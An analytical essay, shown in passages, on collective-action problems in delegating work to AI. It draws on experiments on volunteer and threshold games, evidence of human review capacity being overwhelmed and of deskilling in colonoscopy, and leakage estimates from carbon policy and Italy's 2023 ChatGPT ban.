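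People do better than this in experiments. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested groups of two to twelve people. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but larger groups were also less likely to end up without a volunteer, contrary to the prediction. They explain this by adding random variation to people's choices, which makes it likely that someone in a large group will volunteer even when it isn't in their calculated interest.

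Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people play the game once, for a benefit of €10 and a cost of €5 or €8. Among groups of three, 67% had a volunteer when the cost was €5 and 41% when it was €8. All sixteen groups of fifteen or more had a volunteer, although by the formula a group of fifteen has only about a 52% chance of one at €5 and 21% at €8. But in a group of 103, about a fifth volunteered, so some twenty people each paid €5 for something that one of them could have provided.

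If the hospitals behaved like these people, checking shared software would be the easiest of the four problems, and having more hospitals would help. Still, giving up €5 once is much easier than paying a team of radiologists every year. Waiting is also harmful if the software is already in use. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84% of the groups found one, but two thirds of those did so only in the last moments.

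### When a single defector is enough

With the shared record system, all thirteen hospitals must keep a human in charge, because one faulty system ruins everyone's records. This is a weakest-link problem. If each hospital would lose 0.6 from the damage, a hospital that expects the other twelve to hold back still does better by holding back too. If one delegates and the damage follows, each of the others has given up 0.2 without preventing it.

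So each hospital should hold back only if it thinks the chance that all twelve others will do the same is above one third. If it considers each of them 90% reliable, that chance is 0.9¹², or about 28%, and it will delegate. All thirteen hospitals can therefore end up delegating even if they prefer restraint and trust each other fairly well.

People who all mean well can also produce a defector, without any temptation to defect. In a 2016 article, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem as the unilateralist's curse. It arises when each of several people can take an action that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each judges independently whether it would do more good than harm. Their judgements vary, so the more people there are, the more likely it is that at least one is optimistic enough to go ahead.

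If each actor has a 5% chance of defecting, the chance that all refrain is 86% with three actors and 36% with twenty. For twenty actors to be as safe as three, each would need a less than 0.8% chance of defecting. These figures assume that the actors err independently. Laboratories that read the same safety tests may make the same mistakes, and if their errors coincided perfectly, the chance that all refrain would stay at 95% however many laboratories there were.

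Collective decisions would reduce the risk of honest mistakes. If three actors had to decide by majority, the probability of a mistaken release would fall from 14% to 0.7%. But an actor that expects to profit from defecting has little reason to accept the vote.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 experiment, the groups that knew their threshold came close to a weakest-link problem because they mostly aimed for exactly the 150 chips they needed, which left little to spare if anybody fell short. Two of the 200 students in these groups contributed far less than they had pledged, and each caused one of the 20 groups of ten to fail. A group can reduce this risk by aiming for a few more chips than it needs, but it can't build in such a margin when every member must hold back.

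### Playing through artificial agents

If people increasingly let AI act for them, it matters how well groups do in these games when AI plays. Fernández Domingos and colleagues had some participants choose a program to play the six-person game for them. Three programs each paid a fixed amount, one paid only when the others had paid little, and one paid only when the others had paid enough. Thirteen of these 15 groups reached the target. Other participants set the rules for their own program, and seven of their eight groups reached it.

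Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that the programs worked as commitments. Someone who plays for herself may stop contributing when another player lets her down, while a program carries on with the plan. But there were few groups, and a gap at least as large as that between 8 of 12 and 20 of 23 would arise by chance about one time in six. Groups of three humans and three programs did no better than humans alone, succeeding in 11 of 16 cases. Delegation also made the payoffs more unequal, and most participants said they would rather play themselves next time.

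A larger experiment contradicts the result on success. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), 115 groups of four tried to reach a target of 80 at a risk of 50%. Participants who played through programs contributed more often than those who played for themselves, but only 42 of their 71 groups reached the target in the first game, compared with 37 of the other 44.

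The programs followed fixed instructions, and their owners could not correct them during the game. Some groups overshot the target and others fell short. These misses would hardly matter in an additive game, where every contribution helps, but in a threshold game a group that falls slightly short gets no benefit from what it contributed.

Delegation did seem to make people more resilient. In an unannounced second game, participants whose programs had failed increased their contributions, while groups that had played for themselves and failed contributed less than those that had succeeded. But only seven groups were in that position, so Terrucha and colleagues' suggestion that delegation may help sustain long-term cooperation needs more evidence.

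All these programs followed simple rules that their owners could choose or set. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* also reports experiments in which delegating made people more likely to cheat, including when the delegate was a language model. An agent that sticks to its instructions is a useful commitment only if its owner wants to cooperate.

### Which shape fits which harm

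Lost consumer demand is the clearest additive case, since each dismissed worker spends less. In the account of Acemoglu and colleagues, shared knowledge erodes gradually at first but can end up collapsing. Kulveit and colleagues don't specify how citizens' bargaining power declines. It could shrink with every job AI takes over, or disappear fairly suddenly once a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes.

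One volunteer might be enough to check an AI system for faults if everyone uses the same system and believes the volunteer's warning. In Hila's model, however, a single careful user cannot maintain the common standard.

Accidents at AI laboratories resemble a weakest-link problem in that one catastrophe could harm everyone. But when each laboratory's risk is small, the total risk is nearly the sum of the separate risks, so a laboratory that becomes safer reduces the danger even if its rivals don't. If three laboratories each have a 5% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 14%, close to the 15% that simple addition gives. With twenty such laboratories the chance is 64%, and removing one laboratory's risk completely lowers it by only about two percentage points.

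Researchers disagree about how one laboratory's caution affects the danger of a race. Gan adds up the danger from every laboratory, so caution at any of them reduces the total. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's safety level matters, so caution by a team that would have lost anyway makes no difference. Polborn treats the most reckless player as decisive. Which view is right depends largely on whether AI models can cause a catastrophe before anyone has won the race.

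## Can society's capacity to oversee AI collapse at a critical point?

The hospitals' training course had a threshold because we assumed it would close if fewer than eight hospitals sent trainees. Nobody has set a minimum for human oversight of AI, but it could still collapse at a critical point. Oversight capacity is the amount of AI work that competent humans can check in a given time. It could fall short because AI produces more than people can check, or because people who rely on AI lose the skill to check its work.

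Overload by itself is mostly reversible, but loss of skill can cause further loss, and in mathematical models this can lead to collapse. There is good evidence of overload from one software company, but the evidence for lasting loss of skill is limited and contradictory.

### More work than people can check

Suppose a team of reviewers can check 100 items a day. Items arrive at random times, and some take longer to check than others. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its check, in days, is

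1/(100 − items arriving per day)

If a burst of 50 extra items arrives, the team can only use its spare capacity to work them off:

| Items arriving per day | Average time to clear an item | Time to work off 50 extra items |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 2.5 days |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 10 days |
| 99 | 1 day | 50 days |
| 100 or more | grows without limit | never |

When arrivals rise from 80 items to 95, the average wait grows by little more than an hour, assuming an eight-hour day. Another four items make the wait five times as long. A team this close to its limit is also sensitive to small staff losses. With 95 items arriving, losing 4% of its capacity would lengthen the average wait from 0.2 days to a full day.

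The backlog grows without limit only if the team insists on checking everything. If it lets some items through unchecked instead, oversight declines gradually as arrivals exceed the team's capacity. A team that can check 100 items could still check 91% of them if 110 arrive, and half if 200 arrive. If fewer items arrive later, the team can go back to checking them all.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that colleagues normally review before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

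By April 2026, active developers were opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, though He and colleagues' main estimate attributes only a factor of about 1.5 to AI. The company's total volume was 3.1 times as high, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
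| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the volume of pull requests tripled, people still commented on roughly 1.7 times as many as before (multiplying the shares by the volume), about in line with the growth in reviewers. But the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

Waiting times can give a misleading picture of this. The time within which the company completed 90% of its pull requests peaked at about 66 hours in 2025, then fell because the company let more of its work bypass the review queue, not because the backlog had cleared. For pull requests that received a written human comment, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

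It's less clear whether the software got worse. Developers merged 85% of pull requests at the end, down slightly from 91%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell a little. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. It is much weaker evidence about the quality of review. Lenient reviewers will accept most changes whether or not they are good, and developers undo a change only if somebody notices a problem. Neither figure measures security holes, outages or code that will be hard to maintain. But both figures could also have changed little because AI review works well, or because the old human reviews never caught much.

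Scientific publishing may face the same problem. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that one author can now produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. He expects AI to end up both writing and reviewing the papers. This is an opinion paper, and the company's data are much better evidence of overload.

### Hiring reviewers, or letting AI review

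Organisations can hire and train more reviewers. In the queue example, a team that receives 200 items a day needs a little over twice its present capacity, and the mathematics allows it to grow that much. But reviewers cost money, and a firm may hire too few if others bear part of the damage from unchecked work. Training also takes time. The software company's volume tripled in little more than a year, whereas a specialist doctor takes many years to train.

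AI can also help check the items. If it could reliably clear 120 of the 200, people would have only 80 left to check, and the wait would fall back to 0.05 days.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot that added AI reviews to the human ones at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. In a survey of authors and reviewers, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. But 49.4% agreed that the AI had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said the AI reviews had changed their evaluation of a paper.

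In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Of the criticisms that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. But a second AI reviewer adds less than a second human, because two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 20.9% of cases, compared with 3.4% for two humans.

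This matters if AI reviewers also overlook the same things, which seems likely, although the overlap in their criticisms doesn't prove it. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of serious faults will both miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they always miss the same faults.

AI review can therefore relieve overload considerably, but finding out what it misses takes people who can do the work themselves.

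### Skill lost through disuse

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who faces many similar tasks and hands some of them to AI. Her skill θ lies between 0 and 1, *p* is the share of tasks she delegates, and *a* is the AI's skill. The loss from a task is the squared distance from perfect work, (1 − θ)² if she does it and (1 − *a*)² if AI does. Skill and delegation then change over time as follows:

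dθ/d*t* = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − *p*)(1 − θ) − Δ*p*θ]

d*p*/d*t* = κ*p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − *a*)²]

In the first equation, her skill improves with the tasks she does herself and decays with those she delegates, at a rate set by Δ. In the second, she delegates more if AI does better than she does alone and less if it does worse, adjusting at a speed set by κ.

This system has two stable outcomes. In one she becomes fully skilled and delegates nothing, and in the other she loses her skill and delegates everything. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each. It passes through a balance point at which her skill equals the AI's and she delegates a share of

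*p* = (1 − *a*)/(1 − *a* + Δ*a*)

With Huang and Vishnoi's default values, *a* = 0.5 and Δ = 2, this share is one third. Suppose two people both start with a skill of 0.5, but one delegates 30% of her tasks and the other 40%. The first, just below the boundary, gradually becomes better than the AI and stops using it. The second, just above the boundary, falls behind the AI, delegates more and falls further behind.

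If they kept their shares fixed at 30% and 40%, their skills would settle at 0.54 and 0.43. The collapse therefore comes from the feedback between skill and delegation. In this model, an employer who made everyone do a fixed share of tasks unaided would remove the tipping point, though people would still lose some skill.

Better AI lowers the boundary. At *a* = 0.8, the balance point is at a skill of 0.8 and a delegated share of 11%. Someone with a skill of 0.5 who delegates more than 11% ends up with no skill. This now happens to both people in the example.

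Performance figures would give little warning of a collapse. Delegating can at first improve results for someone who starts out less skilled than the AI, even if she would eventually have done better without delegating. The simulations also suggest that this apparent gain can last much longer when the AI is more capable.

Huang and Vishnoi don't claim that their equations are calibrated to human behaviour. Their analysis depends heavily on the assumption that people who practise enough eventually reach a perfect skill of 1, and so overtake any AI whose skill is lower. If people level off below the AI's standard, delegation may produce better work permanently, and the remaining drawback is that nobody can check it. Complete loss of skill is also an extreme case. In a variant where people learn from the AI's output as fast as they forget, someone who delegates everything ends up with half the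 AI's skill.

### Knowledge that depends on everyone's effort

The person in Huang and Vishnoi's model mostly harms herself, and she could practise more if she looked further ahead. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, looking ahead would not help, because the general knowledge that a person's effort produces mostly benefits others. Their model therefore describes a delegation dilemma that also has a tipping point.

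The tipping point arises because people gain more from effort when general knowledge is rich. A physician who understands a disease learns more from examining a patient than one who doesn't. General knowledge also needs constant renewal because it goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the model, describes a critical stock of knowledge above which people learn enough to sustain it. Below that level, less knowledge leads to less effort, which reduces knowledge further. More accurate AI raises the critical stock by discouraging effort, and beyond a certain accuracy, knowledge collapses regardless of how much there was at the start.

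Whether knowledge can collapse in the model also depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. The disutility of effort *e* is *e*^α/α, so people increase effort until *e*^(α−1) equals the benefit of a little more. Acemoglu and colleagues show that total collapse is a stable outcome only if α − 1 is below 1/4, which means that a small percentage fall in the reward cuts effort by more than four times that percentage. When α − 1 is exactly 1/4, a 10% lower reward cuts effort by 34%, since 0.9⁴ is about 0.66.

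Nobody knows whether people respond this strongly. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), which supplied the earlier physician example, criticises the model for depending on how strongly they respond, which has not been measured. It also objects to the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider AI that generates some new knowledge. In that case, the low outcome retains a little general knowledge, but the basic mechanism remains.

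Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects instead to the model's generations, which consist of identical people who choose their level of effort once and are then replaced. She argues that overlapping generations and people with different preferences would change the conclusions about stability. This is plausible, since older experts can keep teaching after the young have lost the incentive to learn by themselves, but a worked-out model is needed to show how much difference these experts make.

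Some protections already exist. According to Stone Center, AI erodes but does not eliminate knowledge in professions with mandatory training, and communities that pool their knowledge well are more resilient. The more drastic remedy in the model is to temporarily ban AI that gives personal advice, then permanently cap its accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this politically infeasible.

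### Evidence from colonoscopy

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. Allowing for chance, the fall could have been between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

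Budzyń and his co-author Marcin Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the 19 doctors. The doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, so it's hard to believe that they forgot how to recognise an adenoma within three months. They may have started to look less carefully. Zhou mentions another study in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI highlighted growths for them.

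But this was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The earlier and later patients differed, and although Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several differences, they could not rule out others. Zhou notes that they didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel or make clear whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to an examination without AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination also did not fall.

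Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |
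| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the loss may be temporary.

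The two studies also conflict less than they first appear to. The margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study could have missed a moderate loss. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to AI only in the Polish study. Neither colonoscopy study tested the spiral in Huang and Vishnoi's model. Testing it would require following doctors for years to see whether those who lost skill also came to rely more on AI. The two studies also couldn't show what happens to people who never learn to work without AI, since even the inexperienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies.

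### Would local failures spread?

A software company could lose control of its code while hospitals still supervise their AI well. Society's oversight would collapse at a single point only if something linked the many local thresholds at which oversight fails.

The labour market is one such link. Suppose two companies can each check 100 items a day, and 90 arrive at the first and 105 at the second. The second hires enough reviewers away from the first to check eight more items a day. Its average wait is now a third of a day, while the first company's has risen from 0.1 to 0.5 days. Both can keep up because together they can check 200 items a day and receive 195. If they received 205, no division of the reviewers would let both keep up. Sharing staff gives the companies a common limit in place of two separate ones, so they are safer until their combined spare capacity runs out, when both are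 in trouble.

Over a longer period, organisations depend on each other to train the people they will later hire. Many experienced programmers learned to judge code by writing it. If most companies give that work to AI, fewer people will be able to review code in ten years' time, even for companies that want to hire them. A company can hire reviewers away from its competitors, but this doesn't increase the total number.

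Shared tools create a third link, because a laboratory that releases a better model can move Huang and Vishnoi's boundary for users in many sectors at once. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, also find that replacing specialised local systems for combining people's knowledge with a single global one worsens learning about at least one aspect of the world. Sharing knowledge widely may help people learn more, but they may learn less if one AI system does all the combining.

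Differences between sectors make it less likely that oversight will collapse in all of them at once. Medicine requires years of training, the law may require some organisations to keep a human in charge, and AI is more useful for some tasks than for others. He et al. found large differences even within one company. When developers adopted AI, their output rose by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance.

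Separate failures in different sectors therefore seem more likely than a sudden society-wide collapse, at least while tools and training remain varied. But this is a judgement about links that the colonoscopy and software studies did not measure. Separate failures could still be dangerous if one of them affected something all the other sectors depend on, such as software.

### Signs of an approaching threshold

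In the queue example, the team needs 2.5 days to recover from a burst of 50 items when it normally receives 80 a day, and 50 days when it normally receives 99. Recovery time and the share of capacity already in use would therefore be useful warning signs, but organisations should measure them for work that people examine. The software company's overall waiting times, for example, improved in 2026 largely because more of its code bypassed human reviewers.

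An organisation could test whether review still works by planting known faults and counting how many the reviewers find. It could test humans and AI separately to see whether they miss the same faults. If reviewers approve more work and spend less time on each item, but find as many planted faults as before, they may have become more efficient. If they find fewer, oversight is failing even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

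Measuring skill requires people to work without AI now and then. Huang and Vishnoi propose randomly choosing probe tasks for people to do alone, and recording how much they delegate and how well the AI performs by itself. A hospital could have its doctors do some colonoscopies without AI each month, which would also give them practice. It should test newcomers separately, because experienced staff could keep the average high for years while few trainees learned to work unaided.

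These records could also show whether there is a tipping point. If Huang and Vishnoi are right, people with similar skills and slightly different habits should diverge, with some recovering their independence and others relying on AI more and more. If instead everyone loses a little skill and then levels off, the harm is gradual, and even a small reduction in delegation would help.

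## How much activity moves to those who do not hold back?

Even where harm builds up gradually, delegating less helps only as long as others don't take over the work. Suppose an insurer keeps its claims staff, has to charge more than its rivals, and loses a third of its customers to them. If the rivals process claims with AI, those customers' claims go to AI anyway.

When some actors hold back from an activity, leakage is the share of what they give up that others take over. If a group of firms keeps 100 tasks away from AI, and outsiders respond by giving AI 30 more tasks than they otherwise would, leakage is 30%.

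Most research on leakage concerns climate policy. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) defines leakage as the rise in emissions outside a group of countries with a climate policy, divided by the fall inside the group. The ratio can exceed 100% if outsiders pollute more to make the same goods. The same could happen with AI. If 40% of the work given up by those who hold back moves to suppliers whose systems do three times as much harm per task, the extra harm is 120% of the harm avoided, so total harm rises.

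The basic model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas fixes each firm's output, so the thirteen-firm game has no leakage. Real firms can take customers from one another, and work also moves in other ways.

### Where the work goes

Customers of an online service can switch supplier within minutes. A firm that has promised not to automate its own back office can move the work to a contractor that automates it, or to a subsidiary in a country with looser rules. If a government blocks an AI system, people can use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their connection appear to come from another country.

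Staff and investment move more slowly, but they may matter more in the long run because they increase what outsiders can produce. For example, an engineer who leaves a cautious laboratory for a less cautious one takes her skills with her.

Open-weight models are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer can't recall downloaded copies, so a customer who loses access to one laboratory's model may be able to switch to an open-weight model without another laboratory's permission.

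Leakage can also occur without any customer or employee moving. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) describes how the world price of fuel falls when some countries burn less, which encourages others to burn more. For AI, the nearest equivalent to fuel is computing chips. If a laboratory cancels an order for chips, its rivals may get them sooner or more cheaply.

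Holding back can also lead outsiders to reduce the harm they do, which makes leakage negative. A carbon price encourages firms to invent cleaner technology, which may spread to countries that have no carbon price. Similarly, a hospital that insists on checking its AI system might develop a cheap method that other hospitals copy.

### A formula for leakage

Suppose the firms that hold back and the outsiders sell the same service at the same price, and outsiders have a share *S* of the market. Let *e* be the outsiders' supply elasticity, the percentage by which they raise output when the price rises by 1%. Let *d* be the demand elasticity, the percentage by which customers buy less when the price rises by 1%.

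The restraining firms now cut their output by a small amount, equal to *x*% of the market. The service becomes scarcer and its price rises by *p*%. Outsiders respond by supplying an extra *eSp*% of the market, and customers buy *dp*% less. Together, these two responses must fill the gap:

*x* = *eSp* + *dp*

Leakage is the part that outsiders fill, divided by the whole gap. The price change cancels out, which leaves

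leakage = *eS*/(*eS* + *d*)

With *d* at 0.5, this gives:

| Outsiders' supply elasticity | Leakage if outsiders have 10% of the market | Leakage if they have 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 29% |
| 2 | 29% | 62% |
| 20 | 80% | 94% |

The formula assumes that customers don't care who supplies them, that no outsider is large enough to influence the price, and that the restraining firms stick to their cut when the price rises. It also applies only to small cuts, because larger ones increase outsiders' share of the market, and leakage rises with that share. If the restraining firms left the market entirely, with a constant supply elasticity of 2 and demand elasticity of 0.5, outsiders who started with 10% of the market would replace 59% of the lost output, about twice what the table shows. Those who started with 40% would replace 72%. Even a coalition that controls 90% of a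 market therefore can't assume that leakage will be small if it stops altogether.

Software may have a very high supply elasticity. A steelmaker that wants to double its output needs another furnace, whereas a software company can copy its program at almost no cost. Copying an AI model is also cheap, but running it for another customer takes computing power. In the spring of 2026, demand for a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic led to frequent outages and a shortage of computing power, as Mint reported in *The AI price war is heating up*. A supplier in that position can't take on many of a rival's customers at any price. So *e* could be close to zero while suppliers are short of computing power, and very large once they have some to spare.

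### What leakage does to the thirteen firms

Suppose that when one of the thirteen firms holds back, a firm outside the group takes over a share *L* of the work and gives it to AI. The thirteen suffer as much from each task as if one of them had delegated it. The restraining firm still gives up 0.2, but it now spares the group only 0.6 × (1 − *L*). Restraint is worth its cost to the group if

0.6 × (1 − *L*) > 0.2

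that is, if leakage is below two thirds. Without leakage, the group gains 0.4 from one firm's restraint. It gains 0.23 if leakage is 29%, and only 0.03 if it is 62%.

This limit leaves out the profit of the firm that takes over the work. If that firm belongs to the group and saves as much by delegating, the group also gets back part of the 0.2. The group's net gain is then 0.4 × (1 − *L*), which is positive at any leakage below 100%. A national government that cares about its own firms should therefore worry more about work that goes abroad than about work that moves between domestic firms. The restraining firm loses the business in both cases.

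### Models and measurements of carbon leakage

Carbon leakage is the best-studied parallel. Firms in countries that charge more for emissions may lose sales to foreign competitors or move production abroad.

Branger and Quirion collected 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies. Leakage was typically between 5% and 25%, with a mean of 14%, or 6% if the countries also charged for the carbon in their imports. In the newer review by Chen and colleagues, the mean across 25 modelling studies is 27%, and estimates range from −8% to 90%. The kind of model may explain part of the difference. Models of a whole economy give leakage rates about 17 percentage points lower than the others, many of which cover only energy or a single polluting industry.

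Both reviews find less leakage when the group of restraining countries is larger, as the formula predicts. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, covering another 10% of world emissions lowers leakage by almost five percentage points. Who joins can also matter a great deal. One study they cite estimates that leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28% to 3% if China joined the European Union's efforts.

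All of these figures are predictions. Researchers who studied what happened after governments introduced carbon prices have generally found less movement. Chen and colleagues pooled the better observational studies and found no significant effect on international trade in goods or on emissions at regulated companies' sites elsewhere. They did find a significant effect on investment, which was stronger in industries that can relocate easily, and that coal-fired power stations just outside regulated American states generated slightly more electricity. Electricity may be a better parallel to AI than steel is, because customers can't tell one supplier's electricity from another's and it arrives almost instantly over existing lines.

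The trade studies do not by themselves show that the models were wrong. Most cover years in which the European Union gave vulnerable industries many of their emission permits for free, so firms had less reason to leave than they would have had under a full carbon price. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, a study of French manufacturers, suggests another explanation. According to Mirova's summary, regulated firms cut their emissions by 14% to 16% without any detectable loss of output. If they kept producing as much as before, they left no unmet demand for foreign competitors to fill.

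The evidence on multinational companies is contradictory. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, used the emissions that 1,122 companies reported for each region between 2007 and 2014. Chen and colleagues list this work among the studies that found no significant shift within firms. But Känzig, Marenz and Olbert (2024), in *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries*, found a shift when they looked at Africa. They matched almost 16,000 African subsidiaries of more than 1,500 multinationals with maps of emissions. After France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 and Germany did not, emissions around French-owned sites rose by about 2.4% more than around German-owned ones, and the difference grew gradually over the following years.

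Känzig and colleagues point out that company surveys cover mainly large listed firms and don't break emissions down by country, so they could miss such a shift. But their own method may attribute a neighbouring factory's emissions to a subsidiary. They also found that firms facing higher European carbon prices invested less in Europe but no less worldwide, which makes relocation the most likely explanation.

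Still, the 2.4% rise at African sites is relative to those sites' earlier emissions, while a leakage rate is relative to the cut in Europe. Suppose the same companies cut 100 tonnes in Europe. If their African sites had emitted 500 tonnes, a 2.4% rise would be 12 tonnes, and leakage would be 12%. If the sites had emitted 4,000 tonnes, leakage would be 96%. Observational studies often report the percentage change outside the regulated area, which readers can't compare directly with the models' leakage rates.

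### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April, after ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, responded to those concerns. The ban came without warning and applied only to Italy, so economists could compare Italians with their neighbours.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Among those who named an employer or other organisation, Italians became about 50% less likely to publish a new software release during the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, but the effect then disappeared. Only about 2.4% of these programmers published a release on a given day, and broader measures of their output showed no significant change.

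A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers over 36,000 programmers and adds Spain to the comparison. It compares the four working days before the ban with the four after. Overall, Italians' output didn't change significantly, except that they resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers did more, and were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down, though they can't rule out that ChatGPT was just distracting them. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study, instead estimates that Italian users' productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week.

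People quickly looked for ways round the ban. On the first working day, Italian searches for VPNs were 52 points higher, on Google's scale from 0 to 100, than Kreitmeir and Raschky expected based on other European countries. The average gap over the week was about 21 points. The number of Italians using bridges, unlisted entry points to the anonymity network Tor that are hard to block, rose by about 9%. Ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

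These figures show that many people wanted to get round the ban, but not how many did. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no data on daily VPN use, and many employers forbid VPNs on their networks. People could also legally switch to other tools that still worked, such as GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, and the chatbots Claude and Bard. The lack of an overall effect on output could therefore mean that programmers bypassed the ban, that they switched to other tools, or that ChatGPT made little difference to their work in 2023. Only the first two would be leakage, and none of these studies measures how much of it there was.

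A ban on one product, in one country, for less than a month is among the easiest restrictions to get around. A lasting ban on all such tools would leave fewer legal alternatives, but would also give people more reason to learn to bypass it. AI systems have become much more useful for programming since 2023, so users would probably try harder to get around a ban today.

### Customers who move between AI suppliers

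Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, describes a more recent study of American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI up to April 2026. Depending on the company, only 20% to 45% of customers were still subscribed a year later, and switching increased when a company released a major new model. The study's economic model also suggests that customers have become more willing to replace one service with another. The study has not been peer-reviewed, and it leaves out free users and company contracts.

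According to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*, PNC Bank concluded that subscriptions were "getting stickier" but put the average subscription at only seven months. That is longer than a brief trial, but it still fits with most customers leaving within a year.

If a laboratory held back a new model while its rivals released theirs, it could therefore expect to lose many of its individual subscribers within months. It is less clear how many would go to a rival, since some people who cancel may go back to a free version or stop using AI. Customers who do leave for a better model aren't necessarily leaving because of safety restrictions.

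The evidence about restrictions themselves is slight. Mint reports that some Claude users objected to the guardrails on Fable 5, a powerful model that Anthropic released in June 2026. It also reports that companies were turning to cheap open-weight models from China for some tasks, but links this to rising costs. Only customers who left because of the guardrails would count as leakage from restraint, and Mint gives no figures that separate them from those who left over price.

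Rivals can also respond quickly when a supplier withdraws. In August 2026, news emerged that Cursor, a popular programming tool, was likely to lose access to OpenAI's models that November. Anthropic promised to keep increasing the computing power behind Claude on Cursor, Digital Trends reported in *Stung by OpenAI pulling GPT models from Cursor?*. The dispute was commercial and had nothing to do with caution. OpenAI's models also accounted for only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, so a rival could replace them fairly easily. Replacing the main supplier to a whole industry would take far more computing power.

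### When little leaks

Leakage is low when outsiders can't expand, when customers find it hard to leave, or when restraint doesn't reduce what the firm offers. Keeping its radiologists costs a hospital money, but if it still reads every scan on time, patients have no reason to go elsewhere and hardly any of the work moves. An online translation service that insists on human checks, however, would probably lose customers quickly, because it may be slower and more expensive than its competitors.

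Companies find it harder to switch AI suppliers than individuals do because, as Nordqvist notes, they have to consider security, administrative controls and the cost of retraining staff. An insurer that has built its claims process around one laboratory's model may put up with new restrictions for a year, while a student with a monthly subscription would leave at once. A laboratory that adds restrictions is more likely to lose companies that already use several suppliers, because they can shift work between them without rebuilding their processes.

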